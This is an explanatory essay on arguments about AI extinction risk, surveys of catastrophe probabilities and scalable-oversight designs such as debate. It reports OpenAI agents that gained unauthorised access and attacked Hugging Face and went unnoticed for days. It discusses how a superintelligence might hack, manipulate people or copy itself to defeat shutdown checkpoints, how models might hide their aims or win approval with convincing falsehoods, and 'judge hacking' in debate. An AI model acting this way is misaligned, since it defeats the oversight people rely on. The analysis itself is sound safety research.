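Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers can use a new ability without waiting for slow organisations to adopt it. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against misuse, and the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

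Resilience is most useful when people survive the first failure and can recover from it. It can also lower the risk of extinction, because food stores and disease surveillance protect potential survivors. It would do much less against an AI system that had taken control and could prevent any recovery. Someone who thinks such a takeover is plausible has good reason to want prevention as well.

### The normal-technology view after the 2026 incidents

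In a keynote on July 9, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He added that he was not losing sleep over that possibility. He and Kapoor had already acknowledged in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

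Two days after the keynote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's website has a selection of major essays that runs to August 2026. None is about the attack, though they may have discussed it elsewhere. An August essay in the selection uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

The attack counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was for internal research only, so the harm came before any customer could use it. A defender of the normal-technology view could reply that OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, and that better isolation might have stopped them without improving their alignment. That reply is fair, but it doesn't support the view that control is fairly easy, because one of the world's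 leading AI companies had tried to isolate these agents and failed.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday stories encourage countries to race for more powerful AI and let technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Other critics, such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, wanted people to focus on known harms instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument and two others from the popular media. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the paper is not a neutral source.

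Their version of the distraction argument has two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It helps executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that, if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

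Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. The second premise matters most because it depends on attention being a fixed quantity, but concern about one risk can also make people more concerned about others.

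That reply is more convincing about attention than about money, because the same grant money can't be spent on two projects. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion in three online experiments. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could do. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were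 and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing these harms than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

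One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the study's many hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which overstates the findings. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, not how months of coverage affect people or how legislators, editors and research funders divide their time and money.

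Talk of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend campaigning on more immediate concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone could follow that advice and still think extinction is the most important risk.

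### Is human weakness the real danger?

The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine is that people should worry about human weakness instead of superintelligence. Weakness here includes ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice, in organisations as well as individuals. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human weakness.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant weaknesses.
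3. People therefore can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are already other good reasons to reduce these weaknesses.
5. If the third and fourth claims are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human conduct would reduce many of the risks, but reject the conclusion. The conclusion depends on the fifth claim, which doesn't explain why people can't do both. Finding out which weaknesses matter may also require studying the extreme scenarios. For example, a very careful engineer who has never considered that AI agents might cooperate against a test can still fail to prevent it.

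The first claim also has a problem, because separate research groups could each act responsibly and still produce discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call the groups' failure to coordinate a human weakness, but if every harmful outcome counts as human weakness, nobody can use the claim to decide what to fix.

### Would people have enough chances to stop it?

Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an unstoppable doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others say that people could still stop an AI after building it, because it would initially need them to supply its chips and electricity, it couldn't use weapons without access to them, and people could switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI poses an existential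 risk, mainly through malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument in three premises. First, a threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints. Second, these include building it, giving it resources and weapons, automating the whole economy, and failing to shut it down. Third, people could intervene at each checkpoint. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe.

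The argument depends on the third premise. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could hack into systems, manipulate people and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. This answer relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that intelligence doesn't guarantee the power to do these things.

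The checkpoints may also fail together. If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping the system, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. But if a single deception had a 50% chance of working, and would defeat every checkpoint if it worked, all five would fail 50% of the time.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, and then agree not to build it. New abilities are hard to predict, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. But that pause was voluntary, and companies might respond differently to a law or a serious accident.

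The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. It ended without a catastrophe, but OpenAI took several days to notice what its agents had done, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. That delay matters because people can't use a checkpoint they don't know they have reached.

### Company interests and testability

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the extinction thesis unscientific and asked what could falsify it. He also suspected some company leaders of wanting regulations that would shield them from competition. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, is more worried about the power AI companies already have over data and computing, and thinks stories about superintelligence draw attention away from it. El Louadi adopts her argument and adds that an investment bubble has inflated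 the thesis. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objects that AI companies have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ideas of their own, lowering the standard their systems have to meet.

These criticisms may be right about the companies, but that wouldn't make the thesis false. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there were no AI companies to promote. Andreessen invests in AI, so anyone who dismisses arguments from interested parties should dismiss his too. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually protected themselves by downplaying risks.

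Motives matter more when nobody outside a company can check its claims. In May 2026 Google said its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs.

Some people similarly dismissed the Hugging Face attack as marketing. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI lost control of its models, which hacked one of the company's partners, and that law enforcement got involved. METR's investigation makes the marketing explanation even less plausible. Others told Platformer that the agents had no real intentions, or had merely learned from stories about hackers. Either could be true, but the victim would still need to stop the attack.

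Andreessen's question about falsification has a partial answer. Nobody could record the result if AI killed everyone, but earlier steps in the argument lead to testable predictions. The instrumental convergence thesis, for example, suggests that agents will sometimes gain unauthorised access because it helps with their tasks, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If much more capable agents worked on long projects for years without doing this, the argument would be weaker.

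The charge is harder to answer when it concerns deception. People who expect AI systems to hide their aims can treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as concealment. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what would convince them that a model's good behaviour was genuine. One possible test is whether auditors can find aims that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. If they reliably can, their failure to find dangerous aims in a new model would be evidence that it has none.

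Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is also hard to test. They call it almost tautological, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are much easier to check, though a failed prediction would not show that AI could escape human control.

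## Reading and making probability estimates of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity run from a fraction of 1% to more than 99%. Carlsmith showed how he reached his figure of about 5%, but many people who give a number don't explain how they got it. The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

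### What to check before comparing two figures

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, asks forecasters to name a checkable outcome and a deadline. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting for the deadline is not a fully satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die. Readers can still ask what outcome and deadline an estimate refers to.

The word "catastrophe" covers very different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an event in which AI causes at least 50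 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both thresholds are so far below extinction that readers can infer little about its probability from either result.

The deadline attached to a probability estimate often changes as people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the deadline to the next football World Cup, in 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction in the first four would be 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4%. It would be lower if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable.

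Some estimates hold only under a condition. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To use invented numbers, if someone agreed with him but thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, their overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

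Low estimates can have hidden conditions too. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI. Citing their forecasts as a reason not to regulate would then be a mistake.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. The Harvard question asked about "unimpeded" AI progress, and AI had advanced since 2023, which may explain part of the gap, but the main reason is probably that people who choose to attend such an event are unusually worried.

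### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers on this question, including four led by Katja Grace. Her team surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In the general version of the question, which has no deadline, respondents estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

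In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered that version, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When the team pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

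The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median overstates how much opinion moved because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so a small change in the number of people choosing 10% can make it jump. Because 51% of the pooled answers were 10% or above, the median would have fallen below 10% if two researchers in every hundred had chosen 5% instead.

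The middle half of the answers also spans a wide range, from 1% to 25%. Hanania's conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" is a little too strong, since three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%. But a median of 10% doesn't mean that most researchers believe the risk is about 10%.

Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the views of the rest are unknown. The survey team thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That could push the risk estimates in either direction, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to be more dangerous. All the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

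The wording of a question can greatly affect the answer. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Since wording can move a forecast by 56 years, the answers about extinction are probably sensitive to it too.

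Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how an earlier round framed its extinction question. Asking about one dramatic outcome does direct people's attention to it. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. The results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that seems likely next year. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals.

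### Forecasters with a track record

AI researchers know about AI but may have no particular skill at prediction. Superforecasters are people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate, usually on questions about politics and economics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 of them made predictions alongside experts on various risks. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by the end of the century, and a 2.1% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. Kauk reports that experts and superforecasters differed by roughly a factor of ten.

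The institute later had 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, exchange arguments about AI. Neither side changed its view much. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments does not fully explain the gap.

Superforecasters seem to accept that AI will do serious harm but doubt that the harm will grow into extinction. In the institute's 2026 survey, their median probability for the smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. RAND's researchers similarly found extinction far harder to bring about than mass death.

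The forecasters' record is a good reason to take them seriously, but it comes mostly from questions that were settled within a few years and rarely concerned a technology with no close precedent. A forecaster can do well on such questions by assuming that the world will change slowly, but that assumption will fail if it changes quickly.

### Estimates from AI company staff

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Other researchers then gave their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his figure in support of Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", but also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

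Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, comparing it to a coin toss, but gave no timeframe. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high.

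*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not put a number on the risk, and his warning covers more than extinction, unlike Irving's figure.

| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
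|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | None | Median 70% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None | More than 10% |
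| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | None reported | About 50% |

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, so they are not a representative sample of AI company staff. It acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who think AI will probably destroy the world have much more reason to join a safety team than people who think the subject is silly.

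Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make AI know best. The linguist Emily Bender makes a similar complaint about whom the news treats as an expert. They have a point, because building language models doesn't teach anyone how governments respond to emergencies or how pandemics spread. But company researchers see unreleased models and unpublished test results, so their views on how capable AI is becoming and how well its developers can control it deserve more weight.

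The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book about prediction, suspects that some warnings are partly marketing. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than forecasters who give high figures. The Irish Times quotes her as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

### Combining estimates that disagree

The method used to combine several estimates into one number can matter as much as the estimates themselves. For example, if five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% but the mean is about 23%.

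- The median is the middle estimate, 5%.
- The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 90) ÷ 5, or about 23%.
- The geometric mean of the odds gives about 6%.

The last method first converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The five estimates become roughly 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The fifth root of their product is 0.065, which converts back to a probability of 0.065 ÷ 1.065, or 6.1%.

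The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the five people has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The mean depends heavily on the highest estimates. The person who said 90% contributes 18 of its 23 percentage points.

The geometric mean of the odds treats very low and very high estimates alike. If the lowest estimate changed from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean and the median would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.1% to 2.5%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other answers were. This is a problem for the surveys of AI researchers, where some people answered 0% and others 100%.

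The median is the most stable of the three, but it does not reflect how far apart the estimates are. It would still be 5% if the two highest estimates were 6% and 7%, so a survey report should also give the mean and the spread. For the 2023 survey, "5%" and "16%" are both accurate summaries of the same answers, and a campaigner on either side could choose the more convenient one.

None of these methods can correct a mistake that everyone shares. If all five people have read the same faulty argument, combining their estimates gives a more precise number with the same error.

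### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked for a probability, a 90% interval and the most likely cause, and he repeated each query five times. The median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

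The models' estimates were much less spread out than those of the AI researchers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points compared with 23. But Kauk does not treat this agreement as independent evidence. The models' training data probably included published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers' training choices may also have pushed different models towards similar answers.

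Averaging many answers helps much less when the models share errors. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 answers would be about as good as averaging two independent ones, because 241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Price roughly tracks capability, so more capable models may assess the danger better, or their estimates may reflect more of what worried people have written. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. Kauk suggests leaving published estimates out of a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

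AI forecasts are easier to assess when people can check some of them. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If their predictions about smaller disasters turn out to be accurate, people will have some reason to trust their predictions about larger ones, though extinction would still be far more severe than anything they had predicted correctly.

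### The objection that nobody can know

Narayanan and Kapoor think these probabilities should not guide public policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), which reissues an earlier essay with a new preface, they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no records of other species that built superintelligence. They have tried substitutes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

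A good theory could make up for the lack of cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because asteroids obey well-understood physical laws. No theory predicts the behaviour of AI companies, governments and future AI systems nearly as accurately. Carlsmith had to judge the probability of each premise himself, even though his calculation looks like a derivation.

Without records or a theory, the forecaster has only personal judgement, which is hard to test on very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of the disasters happens, which would make the second look better. Telling the two apart would take several hundred forecasts.

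Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Their objection is partly about democracy. If a government restricts the release of open AI models, for example, it burdens people who could reasonably reject its estimate of the risk. They argue that the government owes those people an explanation, and that an expert's estimate of 10% does not provide one.

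### Deciding without a reliable number

The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were too small, or too hard to reduce, to justify intervening. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

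That argument still takes the 10% from the kind of survey that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. But a decision may need much less than an exact probability. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a policy, *f* the fraction of that chance the policy would remove, and *c* the policy's cost as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the policy is worth adopting if

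*p* × *f* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ *f*.

If a policy would halve the risk and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe, it is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 2%. People who put the risk at 5% and 50% should both support it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% should oppose it. If the policy would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%, and the person who puts the risk at 5% should oppose it too.

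*f* is also a guess, which weakens the calculation. The formula does not resolve the complaint about legitimacy either, because the people who bear the burden may dispute every figure in it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has measured the risk at 10%, though nobody has measured it at 0.38% either. An unreliable estimate is no reason to assume the true risk is close to zero. Measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, can be worth adopting even if the probability of catastrophe is low. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be far more burdensome, so its supporters need stronger evidence that the danger is serious and that the ban would work. Much of that evidence would have to concern particular steps in the argument, including whether people can still judge the work of AI systems that are better at it than they are.

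## Designing a way for AI to help judge AI

A model trained on a person's approval learns to produce whatever that person approves of. This works well as long as the person can tell good work from bad, but training also rewards convincing errors that the person can't see.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model can either try to solve hard problems, which gives a correct answer 60% of the time, or write polished answers that are false. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the failed attempts and 80% of the polished falsehoods. Trying earns approval 62% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), less than the 80% for polished falsehoods, so training on the judge's approval favours the falsehoods. If an AI assistant helped the judge reject half of the falsehoods, their approval rate would fall to 50% and training would favour trying.

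Scalable oversight aims to give judges that kind of help. Every design relies on assumptions about the task, the judge or the AI systems, and researchers proposed several designs because an earlier one's assumptions looked too strong.

### Work that people can neither do nor judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how people can supervise them. For the easiest tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For harder tasks, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person may only be able to recognise when it is done well. For still harder tasks, a person can study the finished work and still miss a flaw.

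Training can sometimes go far beyond what people can demonstrate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that no human player could have told AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, which move to make next. AlphaZero could still learn by playing against itself because it is easy to work out who has won a finished game, but there is no equally clear way to score a legal contract.

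### Splitting the work into parts

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. In this method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI system. Developers then train a new system to produce, in one step, the answers that the person and the copies reached together. The process repeats with copies of the new system, which can handle harder subquestions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as automating and amplifying a baseline human judgement.

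The design assumes that people can split hard questions into parts and combine the answers without losing anything important. Small errors can also add up. If a person splits a question into eight parts, then splits each part into eight twice more, there are 512 small questions. If each answer has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, and one mistake spoils the result, the final answer has only about a 60% chance of being right.

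Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, applies a similar idea to judging finished work. Someone assessing a long novel written by AI, for example, could have one AI system summarise the plot and another list contradictions. Developers first train these helpers on evaluation tasks that people can judge more easily. The person rates the novel with their help, a "reward model" learns to predict such ratings, and developers use its predictions to train the system that writes novels. That system may later help people to evaluate something harder still. The design assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it at every stage. If one helper has a blind spot, it will affect the ratings and every system that developers train on them.

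*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes both proposals as ways to turn hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise. Researchers could not realistically test either proposal in 2018 because language models could barely hold a conversation.

### AI critics and written principles

People can often confirm an error they would never have found themselves. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models could also recognise some flaws that they failed to describe, so a critique that reported no flaws was weak evidence that a summary was sound.

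OpenAI applied the idea to computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. Trainers inserted bugs into code, and the model learned to point them out. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist.

False alarms are a serious weakness of AI critics. If a critic's reward depends on convincing the judge, it has the same incentive as the system it criticises and can be rewarded for criticism that sounds right but is wrong. Developers could train another AI system to criticise the critique, but that system's objections might also be false.

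Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, greatly reduces the human labour needed to judge a model's answers. Developers write down principles, such as that answers should not help people commit crimes. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, and developers train it on the improved versions. An AI system then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and these choices provide the reward for further training. Overman and Bayati describe the principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. The method depends on the AI system understanding the principles and recognising when an answer breaks them. It doesn't by itself help anyone judge work that the AI system can't assess, and any mistake the system makes about a principle becomes part of its training.

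The models in these experiments are now obsolete, but frontier companies now use AI to oversee AI more widely. Published work on debate, the most thoroughly analysed design, is still mainly theory and experiments.

### How a debate works

To deal with unreliable critics, Irving and colleagues propose having two AI systems attack each other's arguments. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

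The design depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty should be the best strategy, and developers can train the systems by having them debate repeatedly. After training, people can use the opening answer without holding a debate. Since human judges are expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the judges' verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

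Counting prime numbers, one of their examples, shows how a weak judge could settle a very large question. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes there are up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The right answer is 82,025, but Alice says 82,026. The rules make her say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, but hers must add up to 82,026, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half she has wrong, and she has to split it again. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

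This argument splits in two at each of 20 levels, so it has more than a million end points, but the judge only does some addition and checks one of them. If Alice had instead submitted a list of all the numbers with one mistake in it, a judge who checked a random entry would have found the mistake about once in a million tries. In the debate, the judge finds it because Bob keeps directing the argument towards Alice's weakest claim.

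A debate in ordinary language should narrow in the same way. If Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't list everything about both places. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob has already found somewhere better than her first answer.

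### The comparison with complexity classes

Computer scientists group problems into complexity classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Irving and colleagues use these classes to estimate how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that answers yes or no in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

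- If H answers a question *q* alone, it can solve the problems in the class P.
- If an AI system proposes a solution *x* and H checks it, they can solve the problems in NP. A completed sudoku, for instance, is easy to check.
- If Alice proposes *x* and Bob replies with *y*, Alice wins only if some *x* survives every possible *y*. In symbols, ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*). This covers a class that includes NP and probably much more.
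- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them.

Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge for whom a debate with optimal play gives the right answer. Optimal play means both debaters always find the best move, however much computation that takes. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the true count in every range Alice mentions. Real AI systems can't play optimally on every problem, and Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy.

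A human judge is also less dependable than H. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a true statement that contradicts the judge's beliefs may lose. The rules require the judge to decide against a debater who makes one false claim among several good ones, which may feel unfair. For arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so a weak point counts against them only if they overstate it.

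In one small but encouraging experiment, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% for a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. *Scalable Oversight*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, lists a July 2026 research update. According to the update's title, training on debate games produced more accurate proposals "alongside judge hacking".

### When neither debater can find the flaw

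An argument can contain a flaw that nobody can locate. The researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to determine that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

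Alice claims the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one interval, but he can't tell which, so he has to guess. Alice then divides the interval he chose and makes the same claim about the smaller intervals. If she split the range in two 20 times and only one of the smallest intervals contained a factor, Bob's guesses would lead to it in about one debate in a million.

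The judge could settle this dispute by running the quick test, but many real arguments have no such test. In those cases, lying is easier than refuting a lie, because Alice can build her argument with little computation, while Bob would need more computation than anyone has to refute it.

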